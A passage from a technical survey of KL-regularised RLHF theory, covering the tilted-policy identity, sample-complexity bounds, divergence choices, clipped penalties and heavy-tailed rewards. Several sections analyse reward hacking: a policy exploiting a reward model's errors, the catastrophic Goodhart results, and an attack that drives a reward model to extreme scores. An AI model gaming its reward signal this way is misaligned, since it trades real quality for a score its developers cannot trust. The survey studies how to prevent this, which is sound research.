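where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The KL divergence of any policy π from π_r is the average, over responses y from π, of

log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β + log Z.

The first three terms average to KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r]/β, which is −J_β(π)/β. Rearranging gives

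J_β(π) = β [ log Z − KL(π ‖ π_r) ].

With many prompts, both terms become averages over prompts. The derivation needs Z to be finite, which bounded rewards guarantee.

Since Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, π_r is the unique optimum when every distribution is allowed. Any other policy π has an objective value exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_r) lower. If training is limited to a smaller class of policies, the best policy in the class is the one with the lowest KL(π ‖ π_r). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) therefore describes training as a projection of the policy class onto the tilted policy.

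The projection can be quite unlike its target. In an example of Dymetman's, a prompt has three right answers, with reward 1, and two wrong ones, with reward 0. The base model gives the right answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Suppose the class contains two policies. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among the right answers. The second is right 98% of the time but gives the same right answer in 88% of cases. Under the identity, the second policy scores higher once β is below about 0.064, although the first is much closer to the target's probabilities. In a restricted class of language models, the same effect can push training towards a few repeated answers.

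### Right and wrong answers

The formulas are simplest for binary rewards, such as those from a program that checks answers to maths problems. If the base model is right with probability A, tilting multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). To reach accuracy μ, a developer therefore needs

β = 1 / [ log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(A/(1 − A)) ].

| Base model's accuracy | β for 90% accuracy | β for 99% accuracy | KL divergence at 90% accuracy |
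|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.76 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 3.82 |
| one in a million | 0.06 | 0.05 | 12.1 |

The same β therefore has different effects on different base models and prompts. With β = 0.23, a prompt that the base model gets right half the time reaches about 99% accuracy, while one it gets right 1% of the time stays below 50%. Dymetman suggests that developers instead choose a target accuracy, estimate A by sampling from the base model, and compute β from the two.

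As β goes to zero, the tilted policy approaches the base model conditioned on being right. Wrong answers disappear, and the right ones keep their relative probabilities. Of all the policies that are always right, the limit is the closest to π_ref, at a KL divergence of log(1/A), or 2.3 for A = 10%. Without the penalty, every policy that is always right earns the same score, including one that gives a single memorised answer every time. The penalty breaks this tie by favouring policies closer to π_ref.

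Projecting directly onto the conditioned base model doesn't work for language models. KL(π ‖ ·) from that target is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer some probability. A softmax gives every answer some probability, so the divergence is infinite for every language model and can't be used to rank them.

### Why small reward errors cost less

Suppose developers fit a reward r̂ and then train perfectly, so that they obtain π̂, the tilted policy under r̂. Write Δ = r̂ − r* for the error. By the identity, π̂ falls short of π* by β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*). Both policies tilt the same π_ref, so π̂ is just π* tilted by a further exp(Δ/β), and calculating the divergence gives

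J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ Var(Δ) / (2β).

The variance is over responses, under whichever policy on the path from π* to π̂ makes it largest. The policies on this path are proportional to π* exp(tΔ/β), with t between 0 and 1. An error that raises every reward equally has zero variance and causes no loss, which is consistent with the fact that comparisons only give information about differences in reward.

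If the error does not exceed u on any response, the shortfall is at most u²/(2β). The bound in the previous section, which holds with or without a penalty, was 2u. With β = 0.1 and u = 0.01, the new bound is 0.0005 and the old one is 0.02.

The square arises because the penalised objective is smooth and nearly flat around its optimum, so a small change in the policy hardly lowers it. Without a penalty, the best policy can switch entirely from one response to another after a tiny change in the rewards. Suppose π_ref writes two responses equally often, the first is better by 0.01, and the reward model wrongly puts the second ahead by 0.01. Without a penalty, the trained policy always writes the second response and loses 0.01. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes the first response 52.5% of the time and the trained policy writes it 47.5% of the time, for a loss of 0.0005. If both reward differences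 were half as large, the unpenalised loss would halve and the penalised loss would fall to a quarter.

Errors in a fitted reward typically shrink as 1/√n with n comparisons, so the squared error shrinks as 1/n. Reducing the shortfall to ε then takes about 1/(βε) comparisons, while an unpenalised problem needs about 1/ε². Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1 that is 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. The penalty reduces the number of comparisons only when ε is smaller than β. When ε is larger, the linear bound is tighter and the 1/ε² rate applies again.

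The same calculation applies when annotators judge new responses in every round of training. After t rounds the shortfall is around 1/(βt), so the total over T rounds is about log(T)/β. Without a penalty, the worst-case total grows as √T. Over a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) credit two 2025 papers by Zhao and colleagues with proving the logarithmic bound for online learning and the 1/ε rate for fixed datasets.

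This argument is incomplete because the variance of Δ is taken under policies near π*, whereas fitting makes the error small on the responses that annotators compared. Zhao and colleagues address this with pessimism for fixed datasets and with optimism online, where the learner adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses so that it tries them.

### Learning without bonuses

Wu and colleagues show that the learner can do without either device. In their method, which they call greedy sampling, the learner fits a reward to all the comparisons so far and tilts π_ref by it, with no adjustment for uncertainty. In each round it writes one response with the current policy and one with π_ref, and an annotator picks the better. (The greedy policy of the previous section always gave the response with the highest fitted reward. This one still samples at random.)

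This works because, with rewards in [0, 1], tilting can change a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β). The learner therefore keeps trying every response π_ref can produce, even one it currently underrates. Without a penalty, it could drop a good response after a few votes happened to go against it, and never discover the mistake.

Wu and colleagues prove that total regret is at most a constant times

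exp(1/β) · d · log(N T/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include r*, and d is the eluder dimension. They obtain the same rates for preferences that don't come from a reward. In that case two copies of the policy compete for annotators' votes, each paying a KL penalty, and the learner looks for the unique equilibrium of this game. The best earlier results for this setting were √T online and 1/ε² for fixed datasets.

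The factor exp(1/β) is the price of leaving out the bonuses, and it grows quickly as β falls. For a fixed dataset and Bradley-Terry choices, the theorem requires

n ≥ (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε,

where C measures how well the data cover the pairs of responses that π_ref would write. The numerical part is about 120 for β = 1 and 80 billion for β = 0.1. In simulations with six possible responses, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism, but Wu and colleagues ran them with β = 1, where the factor is harmless. The theorem establishes the rate, and it doesn't explain why greedy training would work with the small penalties in the table above.

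A follow-up, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026), counts only the true reward lost by always giving the response with the highest fitted reward. By this measure, total regret under greedy sampling stays below a fixed constant however long training goes on, and a fixed dataset of about log(1/ε) comparisons is enough for a regret of ε.

Kang's theorem assumes that r* belongs to a compact class of reward functions and that, for every function in the class, the best response to each prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. The learner then chooses a wrong response only if the fitted reward has a sizeable error, and the probability of such an error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The fast rate therefore comes from the margin. The penalty affects only which responses the learner tries online, and the result for fixed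 datasets doesn't depend on β.

The margin condition is hard to defend for text, where an excellent answer usually has a near-copy that differs by a comma. Kang reasonably argues that people can't reliably distinguish such small differences, but the theorem as stated doesn't allow ties. Even the simulations don't satisfy the condition. Kang searched for a test problem with a clear margin and found one in which the best response leads by at least 0.27 on every prompt, but the class of fitted rewards includes one that ranks all responses equally. Regret still levelled off after about 100 rounds, so the margin condition may be stronger than necessary.

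### Other divergences, wrong models and random transitions

Three lines of work from 2026 relax other parts of the set-up. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a general f-divergence, the average of f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y from π_ref, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. KL is the case f(x) = x log x. The paper gives an optimistic algorithm with regret of order log T. A second algorithm samples more often where a small change in reward would change the policy most, and its final shortfall is of order 1/T once T is large. Both results assume Bradley-Terry choices, rewards in [0, 1] and a finite class of reward functions that contains r*.

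They also require the derivative of f to be invertible and undefined at zero, which ensures that the best policy gives every response some probability. This rules out total variation and the pure chi-squared divergence, f(x) = (x − 1)², under which the best policy may give a response zero probability. A sum of chi-squared and KL is allowed, and its constant in the regret bound is smaller than KL's. The smaller constant doesn't make the sum a better choice, because each bound is on regret against the optimum of its own objective. A strong penalty makes that optimum easy to approach partly by keeping it close to π_ref.

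*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where no candidate reward function is exactly right. It assumes that some candidate is within ζ of r* on every prompt and response, which is demanding for text because it includes every string, even gibberish. It also assumes that the learner knows ζ and can enlarge its bonuses accordingly. By the variance bound above, training on the closest candidate could leave a shortfall of up to ζ²/(2β) even with unlimited data, which is 0.0125 for ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1. In the bandit version, the learner sees noisy rewards rather than comparisons. For problems with several steps, the paper assumes without proof that the learner's confidence bounds are valid.

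Hong and colleagues' analysis allows only the reward class to be wrong, and the policy can be any distribution. The greedy and f-divergence results also assume that training returns the exact optimum for the fitted reward. If a network can't represent π*, the identity implies a loss of at least β times the smallest divergence from π* within the network's policy class, regardless of how much data is used.

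Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, allows random, unknown transitions, such as those that arise when a model uses tools. The setting is a finite decision process with K state-action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The identity carries over, with the divergence now between distributions over whole trajectories. If the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state, it needs about

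K H³ / (ε · max{ε, β})

samples, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better when ε is small. Earlier guarantees for ε below β grew with H⁵. Liu's algorithm is greedy too: it estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated problem as if they were exact. The analysis is tabular, so K would be astronomically large for text.

Learning from a fixed dataset is harder: in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026), the lower bound gains a factor C, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. A pessimistic algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors when β is at least 1.4H. At that strength, the best policy can raise the probability of an action by a factor of at most about two. For weaker penalties, Liu proves a rate with a factor of H⁴, or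 H³ once the data contain enough samples of every relevant pair.

The offline paper also shows how greedy learning can fail. At one state, π_ref picks a main action half the time, and this action succeeds in 75% of cases. It spreads the other half over about n/H rare actions, each of which succeeds in 50% of cases. Many rare actions appear only once in the data, and about half of these succeed on that one try, which makes them look perfect. If β is small, the greedy learner moves at least half its probability onto rare actions and loses at least 9% of the highest attainable value. This happens however large n is, because the number of rare actions grows with n. A pessimistic learner avoids the rare actions.

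This failure doesn't contradict the guarantee for greedy sampling, because at such small values of β the exponential factor exceeds the number of tries in the data. Text resembles the example in that annotators almost never see the same response twice. Liu's learner treats every action separately, but a reward model that generalises well across similar responses would reduce the problem.

### What happens as β goes to zero

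Every bound that contains β compares the trained policy with the penalised optimum π*, which still gives some probability to worse responses. Suppose the best response to a prompt has probability p under π_ref. A policy that always produces this response incurs a penalty of β log(1/p), and π* scores at least as well on J_β, so the average true reward of π* is within β log(1/p) of the best possible. Setting β = ε / log(1/p) guarantees a gap of at most ε.

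Substituting β = ε/log(1/p) into 1/(βε) gives log(1/p)/ε², so the fast rate disappears. Liu reaches the same conclusion for decision processes, where using the penalty only to approximate the unpenalised optimum brings the requirement back to K H³/ε². The guarantee for greedy sampling weakens far more, because its factor exp(1/β) becomes (1/p)^(1/ε), which is 10^20 for p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

When β is very large, the guarantees are easy to satisfy and nearly uninformative. The untrained policy π_ref is the tilted policy for a fitted reward of zero everywhere. The error in that fitted reward is −r*, whose variance is at most 1/4 for rewards in [0, 1], so π_ref has regret of at most 1/(8β). With β = 10, its regret is at most 0.0125 before any comparisons are collected. Low regret is therefore not very informative unless π* is also known to be much better than π_ref.

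### Overoptimisation and the chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to stop training from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, as it did in the previous section's examples. According to Liu's summary of their argument, the penalty doesn't prevent overoptimisation even when the data cover a good policy well, and they replace it with a chi-squared-type regulariser.

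A bound in Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, helps to explain why. If s is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on responses from π_ref, its average error on responses from π is at most

s · √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)), where 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y).

This factor can be large even when the KL divergence is low. If π gives 10% probability to a response that π_ref produces once in a million times, the KL divergence is only about 1, but the factor is about 100. This happens because KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself.

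Penalising 1 + χ² directly, with weight β, restores the guarantee. For any β, the error bound above is at most β(1 + χ²) + s²/(4β), so the penalty offsets all but s²/(4β) of the error that the policy could exploit. Let C be the value of 1 + χ² for any policy we want to compare with the trained one. If β = s/(2√C), the trained policy's true reward is at most 2s√C below that of the comparison policy. The data need to cover only the policy that one wants to match, as with the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues, but the reward needn't be linear.

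An example with rewards in [0, 1] shows the difference.

| Responses | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bad | one in a million | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.001. With a KL penalty, the average true reward is at most 0.504 for any β, compared with 0.501 for π_ref. Under KL, a response's probability grows exponentially with its fitted reward. The good response has a lead of 0.1 in fitted reward and the bad one has a lead of 0.5, so any β low enough to make the good response common makes the bad one even more common. Under the chi-squared penalty, probability grows only linearly with fitted reward. With β = 0.00005, the value from the rule above, the policy produces the good response 99.6% of the time and its average true reward is 0.598.

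Even with this repair, if π_ref writes the best response once in a million times, C is a million and the guarantee is 1,000 times looser than for π_ref itself. The penalty also doesn't help with mistakes on common responses, because the ratio is never large for them. Huang and colleagues combine chi-squared with KL, and the f-divergence theory of Wu and colleagues covers this mixture.

### Estimated and clipped penalties

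Theory uses the exact KL divergence, which nobody can compute for a language model because it sums over all possible responses. Developers estimate it by averaging the log-ratio ℓ = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over sampled responses. A few extreme values can dominate that average, so developers often clip ℓ to the range from −τ to τ.

Tang and colleagues analyse what clipping does to the measured value of J_β. For a fixed policy, n prompts and k responses per prompt, the sampling error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

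(1 + 2βτ) · a, with a = √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nk)).

This error shrinks with more data, although extra responses per prompt reduce only the second term of a. Clipping also introduces a bias of up to β times the average amount by which |ℓ| exceeds τ. More data doesn't reduce this bias, because clipping changes the objective.

Lowering τ reduces noise but increases bias. The sum of the bounds on noise and bias is smallest when a fraction 2a of the sampled log-ratios lies beyond τ. With four responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, this means clipping the most extreme 4.4% of log-ratios for 10,000 prompts and 0.44% for a million. The theorem assumes that τ is chosen in advance, so Tang and colleagues present choosing it from the same sample as a heuristic. Their bounds apply to the accuracy of scoring a policy and don't show that training on the clipped objective finds a good one.

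Clipping the log-ratio can also remove the KL penalty's protection against very rare mistakes when fitted rewards stay in [0, 1]. With β = 0.1, the exact penalty for always writing a response that has probability one in a million under π_ref is 1.38, which exceeds the largest possible reward. Clipping at τ = 5 caps the penalty at 0.5, so a policy that always writes this response scores higher than π_ref if the response's fitted reward is more than 0.5 above π_ref's average. The identity at the start of this section also fails for the clipped objective, so the proof that the tilted policy is the unique optimum no longer holds.

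## What changes when rewards are not bounded?

A typical reward model can output any number, but almost every guarantee so far assumes rewards in [0, R_max]. Proofs use this bound to limit how much reward a policy can gain by moving a given distance from π_ref, and to ensure that annotators' choices reveal enough about the size of a reward difference.

### How much reward a small divergence can buy

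Let D be the KL divergence of a policy π from π_ref. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses differ by at most √(D/2). This applies to the set of responses with reward above t, for every t. Average reward is the integral of the probability of exceeding t, with t running from 0 to R_max, so moving from π_ref to π can raise it by at most

R_max · √(D/2).

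For example, if D = 0.02, the gain is at most a tenth of R_max. If t could be arbitrarily large, this argument would not bound the gain.

Some unbounded rewards still obey a similar limit. By the identity in the previous section, J_β(π) is at most β log Z, so for every β > 0,

E_π[r] ≤ β · D + β · log E_ref[exp(r/β)].

This is useful whenever the last average is finite for some β. If the tails of the reward under π_ref are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best choice of β limits the gain to s√(2D). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bound of this form. Rewards in [0, R_max] satisfy the condition with s = R_max/2, which gives Pinsker's limit again. The limit therefore depends on how fast the probability of high rewards falls, and doesn't require a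 maximum reward.

### The exp(R_max) factor in preference learning

Large rewards cause a different problem when the learner sees only comparisons. Guarantees weaken where the logistic curve flattens, as the error bound of Zhu and colleagues showed. The curve's slope at a reward difference of R_max is about exp(−R_max), which puts a factor of about exp(R_max) into the error bounds. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that in linear models this factor can be exponential in the size of the features and parameters.

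Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exp(R_max) factor to a poor choice of comparisons. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 9 and 10, and the goal is to learn which is better. If annotators compare each one with a response of reward 0, the two win 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, and telling these rates apart reliably takes about 200,000 votes on each. If the comparison response has reward 8.5 instead, the two win 62% and 82% of the time, and about 80 votes on each are enough. Many online methods draw the comparison response from π_ref, so the votes become less informative as the policy improves.

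Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore keeps replacing the opponent. In each of about R_max training stages, annotators compare responses from the current policy with responses from a fixed opponent, initially π_ref. The policy at the end of one stage becomes the opponent in the next. Even a very weak opponent is useful for one stage, because a policy that beats it nearly as often as the best policy does must have a reward higher than the opponent's by some constant amount. Eventually the opponent is good enough that the reward gap between it and the best policy falls on the steep part of the logistic curve. The algorithm also adds its exploration bonus to the predicted probability of winning instead of to the predicted reward.

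The resulting guarantee needs a number of comparisons of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε²,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d the number of features. The seventh power is steep too. Ignoring constants, it is smaller than the factor of roughly exp(2R_max) in Zhu and colleagues' bound only when R_max exceeds about 7, at which point the worse response may win only once in 1,100 comparisons. The theorem also assumes that the class contains r*, that choice probabilities are linear in known features (an appendix relaxes this), and that the best policy isn't too far from π_ref in KL divergence.

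In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a simplified version of SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for repeated rounds of DPO. The gain is small, but another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the explanation more directly. When they drew one response in each pair from π_ref, the trained model beat the base model 89% of the time, close to the 91% when both responses came from the current policy. But the distribution of its rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds, because it had already learned to beat π_ref and could learn little more from it.

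Later work still measures uncertainty in votes. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the bonus inside the logistic function, so no bonus can be worth more than one certain win. However, the exponential remains in the analysis of greedy sampling, where *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension from the regret bound of Wu and colleagues but keeps a factor of exp(2/β).

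### Catastrophic Goodhart

A given KL divergence no longer limits reward at all when high rewards are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. Power laws such as 1/t² are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. As before, the fitted reward r̂ is the true reward r* plus an error Δ.

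Kwa and colleagues prove that if the fitted rewards of responses from π_ref are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average fitted reward above M and a KL divergence from π_ref below ε. This holds whether or not the error in the fitted reward is independent of the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't rise noticeably at such a small divergence. The average fitted reward can then grow without limit without the responses getting noticeably better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

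One such policy raises the total probability of responses with fitted reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and lowers the probability of all others to compensate, keeping the proportions within each group. Responses in the first group have rewards above t, so the average rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(r̂ > t)). With heavy tails the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. If the policy class is unrestricted, a policy can produce this distribution token by token, because any distribution over whole responses determines the probability of each next token.

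Take P(r̂ > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1, which gives π_ref an average fitted reward of 2, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Probability above t under π_ref | Probability above t under the new policy | KL divergence | Rise in average fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a million | one in 100 | 0.08 | about 20 |
| 1 million | one in a trillion | one in 100,000 | 0.00015 | about 20 |
| 1 billion | one in 10^18 | one in 100 million | 0.0000002 | about 20 |

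The average reward rises by 20, twice the guaranteed minimum, because rewards above the threshold t average 2t under this power law. When t is a million, the new policy changes only one response in 100,000, so if true rewards lie in [0, 1], their average changes by at most 0.00001. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.017.

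With heavy-tailed fitted rewards, Z is infinite for every β, so J_β has no maximum and the tilted policy doesn't exist. The identity that supports the fast rates in the previous section then no longer holds. Hong and colleagues, for example, assume light-tailed noise and list the heavy-tailed case as an open problem.

Training won't necessarily find these policies. Kwa and colleagues say these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training.

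### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true reward of the tilted policy grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that r* and Δ are light-tailed and independent under π_ref, r* has no upper limit, and r̂ has a continuous distribution.

Independence does most of the work here. The factor exp((r* + Δ)/β) is the product of exp(r*/β) and exp(Δ/β), so when r* and Δ are independent, tilting changes the distribution of true rewards exactly as it would without any error. (The theorem also needs Z to be finite for every β. Normal tails satisfy this, but exponential tails, which count as light, don't satisfy it once β is small.)

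They obtain a similar pair of results for a policy that samples from π_ref and keeps only responses whose fitted reward is above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward r* returns to its average under π_ref if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of r*. The average grows without limit if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and r* has no upper limit. Both results require the error and r* to be independent.

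Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and show how much depends on it. Let r* be standard normal. Let the error be normal with standard deviation 2 when r* is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all very high fitted rewards now belong to responses of middling quality. As the threshold rises, the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but even within the middling range the better responses are more likely to pass the threshold.)

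Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a related dependence in practice. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The problems came from mathematics and programming, so they knew which answers were right. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance.

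In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the larger variance. Accuracy then rises with N at first, but eventually falls towards zero because the highest scores come from wrong answers. In some of Yano and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell as N grew.

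The same thing happens under a KL penalty. Let a be the lead of right answers in average score, and b the amount by which the variance of wrong answers is larger. Tilting multiplies the odds of a right answer by

exp( a/β − b/(2β²) ).

Suppose the base model is right half the time, right answers earn one point more reward on average, and the standard deviation of the reward is 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, so that a = 1 and b = 1.25. Accuracy peaks at 60% with β = 1.25, falls back to 50% with β = 0.625, and is 0.25% with β = 0.25. Both reward distributions are normal, so verifying that the reward model is light-tailed would not protect a developer against this loss of accuracy.

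### What do the tails of reward models look like?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly, and the best one they found had a reward of only 2.2 and a probability under Llama of about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama, and its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher.

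Newer measurements mostly agree. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 completions for each of two partial answers to a competition problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. Each distribution of scores had an irregular body, but its upper tail closely followed a normal curve. *BEACON* (2025) describes scores from a Nemotron reward model as roughly normal with occasional low outliers, which don't matter here because training moves a policy only toward high rewards.

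Plots like these are weak evidence about tails. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested the standard estimator of tail shape on toxicity scores. The estimator gives a tail index, which is zero for tails that decay exponentially and positive for power laws. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 1,570 tail scores from each, or about 31,000 prompts if the tail is the top 5%. The top 5% of Kwa and colleagues' Llama sample contains 800 scores. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to raise its index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Squeezing scores into [0, 1] also distorted the estimates, since raw toxicity probabilities gave indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, while converting them to log-odds brought the indices close to zero.

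A sample of 16,000 responses also can't reveal what happens once in a trillion, and training pushes the policy toward such rare responses if they score highly. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack another Skywork model by passing it token sequences directly, without including the prompt or converting the tokens to text. Under a KL penalty, the policy's rewards developed a heavy upper tail. The policy's score from a second reward model, which wasn't used in training, rose and then fell. The attack is artificial, since a normal pipeline would pass the text of both prompt and response, but it suggests that a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary responses and still give extreme scores to unusual ones.

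Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = log E_π[ (π/π_ref)^(α−1) ] / (α − 1),

which gives more weight to large probability ratios. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the 1 + χ² from the previous section. In all three rows of the table above, D₂ is about 4.6, even though the KL divergence shrinks almost to nothing.

A fixed budget for the divergence D_α provably limits the average fitted reward if the probability that the fitted reward exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/C)^θ) for some positive C and θ. This condition allows many heavy tails but excludes power laws. The limit applies to the fitted reward, so it doesn't show that the true reward improves. The limit also doesn't shrink to zero when the divergence does.

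In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping their sign. They measured quality with a stronger reward model. Quality rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. All runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties were also stronger. This may explain part of the difference.

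### Isn't every real reward bounded?

A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many responses, so one of them has the highest reward. Z is then finite, the tilted policy exists, and no reward distribution is strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this but argue that a distribution is effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to sufficiently large values.

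How large is sufficient depends on β. Multiplying all rewards and β by 10 leaves the tilted policy unchanged, so the ratio R_max/β is what matters for training. (For preference learning R_max matters by itself, because Bradley-Terry ties the size of a reward difference to a choice probability.)

Suppose rewards follow the 1/t² law but are capped at R_max = 1 million. Responses with this maximum reward have a total probability of one in a trillion under π_ref. A policy that produces only these responses gets a reward of a million and a KL penalty of 27.6β, so it beats π_ref for any β below about 36,000. At a higher β, an ordinary reward advantage of 1 would change the odds of a response by less than 0.003%. So even with bounded rewards, no value of β both prevents the exploit and lets the policy learn from ordinary reward differences.

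In general, a bound protects against mistakes on responses whose total probability under π_ref is well below exp(−R_max/β). The adversarial sequence that Kwa and colleagues found is harmless by this standard. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy would produce it often only if its fitted reward were about 134 points above that of ordinary responses, and its lead was less than 3. The ratio R_max/β also affects how much computation training may require.

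### Unanimous preferences

Bradley-Terry can produce unbounded rewards, because no finite reward difference fits the data when every annotator prefers y to y′. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when the reward difference is infinite, the tilted policy gives y′ zero probability, however large the KL penalty coefficient β is.

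Small datasets easily produce unanimous votes, even though true unanimity may be rare. If 80% of annotators prefer y and three of them vote, all three choose y with probability 51%. The best fit to those votes is again an infinite reward difference.

DPO is especially vulnerable to unbounded rewards. Its loss on a comparison keeps falling as the winner's probability grows relative to the loser's, so if the same response always wins, the exact minimum gives the loser zero probability. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, developers using ordinary RLHF regularise the reward model, which then underfits and gives finite rewards. This underfitting therefore helps to keep the policy near π_ref.

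Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues place both methods in a family of objectives,

E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed comparison distribution μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Bradley-Terry holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), which goes to infinity as q approaches 1. Under this choice, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.6% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 73%.

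They propose Ψ(q) = q instead and call the method identity preference optimization (IPO). The reward is then the probability of beating a response from μ, which lies between 0 and 1 and requires no Bradley-Terry assumption. Like DPO, IPO fits the policy to comparisons directly, but its target is finite. For each compared pair, the loss is smallest when training has multiplied the odds of the winner over the loser by exp(1/(2β)). If there are only two responses, each with probability 1/2 under both π_ref and μ, and annotators all prefer the same one, the trained policy writes the preferred response 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.1.

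IPO's finite target applies only to responses that annotators compared. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a policy that minimises the IPO loss while moving probability to a third response outside the data, so the policy's KL divergence from π_ref can be arbitrarily large.

IPO also loses information about strong preferences. Suppose the responses in μ have a Bradley-Terry reward of 0, and two candidates have rewards of 5 and 10. The candidates win 99.3% and 99.995% of the time, so with β = 0.1 IPO favours the better one by a factor of only 1.07, whereas RLHF favours it by a factor of e^50. Their win rates would differ more if they were compared with stronger opponents, as in the method of Chen and colleagues. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the IPO policy in which the choices of opponents and π_ref appear separately.

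### Clipping and squashing rewards

Developers can also bound the rewards directly, by clipping or squashing them. Clipping replaces every reward above a ceiling with the ceiling. For instance, researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. Squashing applies a bounded increasing function, such as the logistic curve, which preserves the order of responses but shrinks the differences between high rewards.

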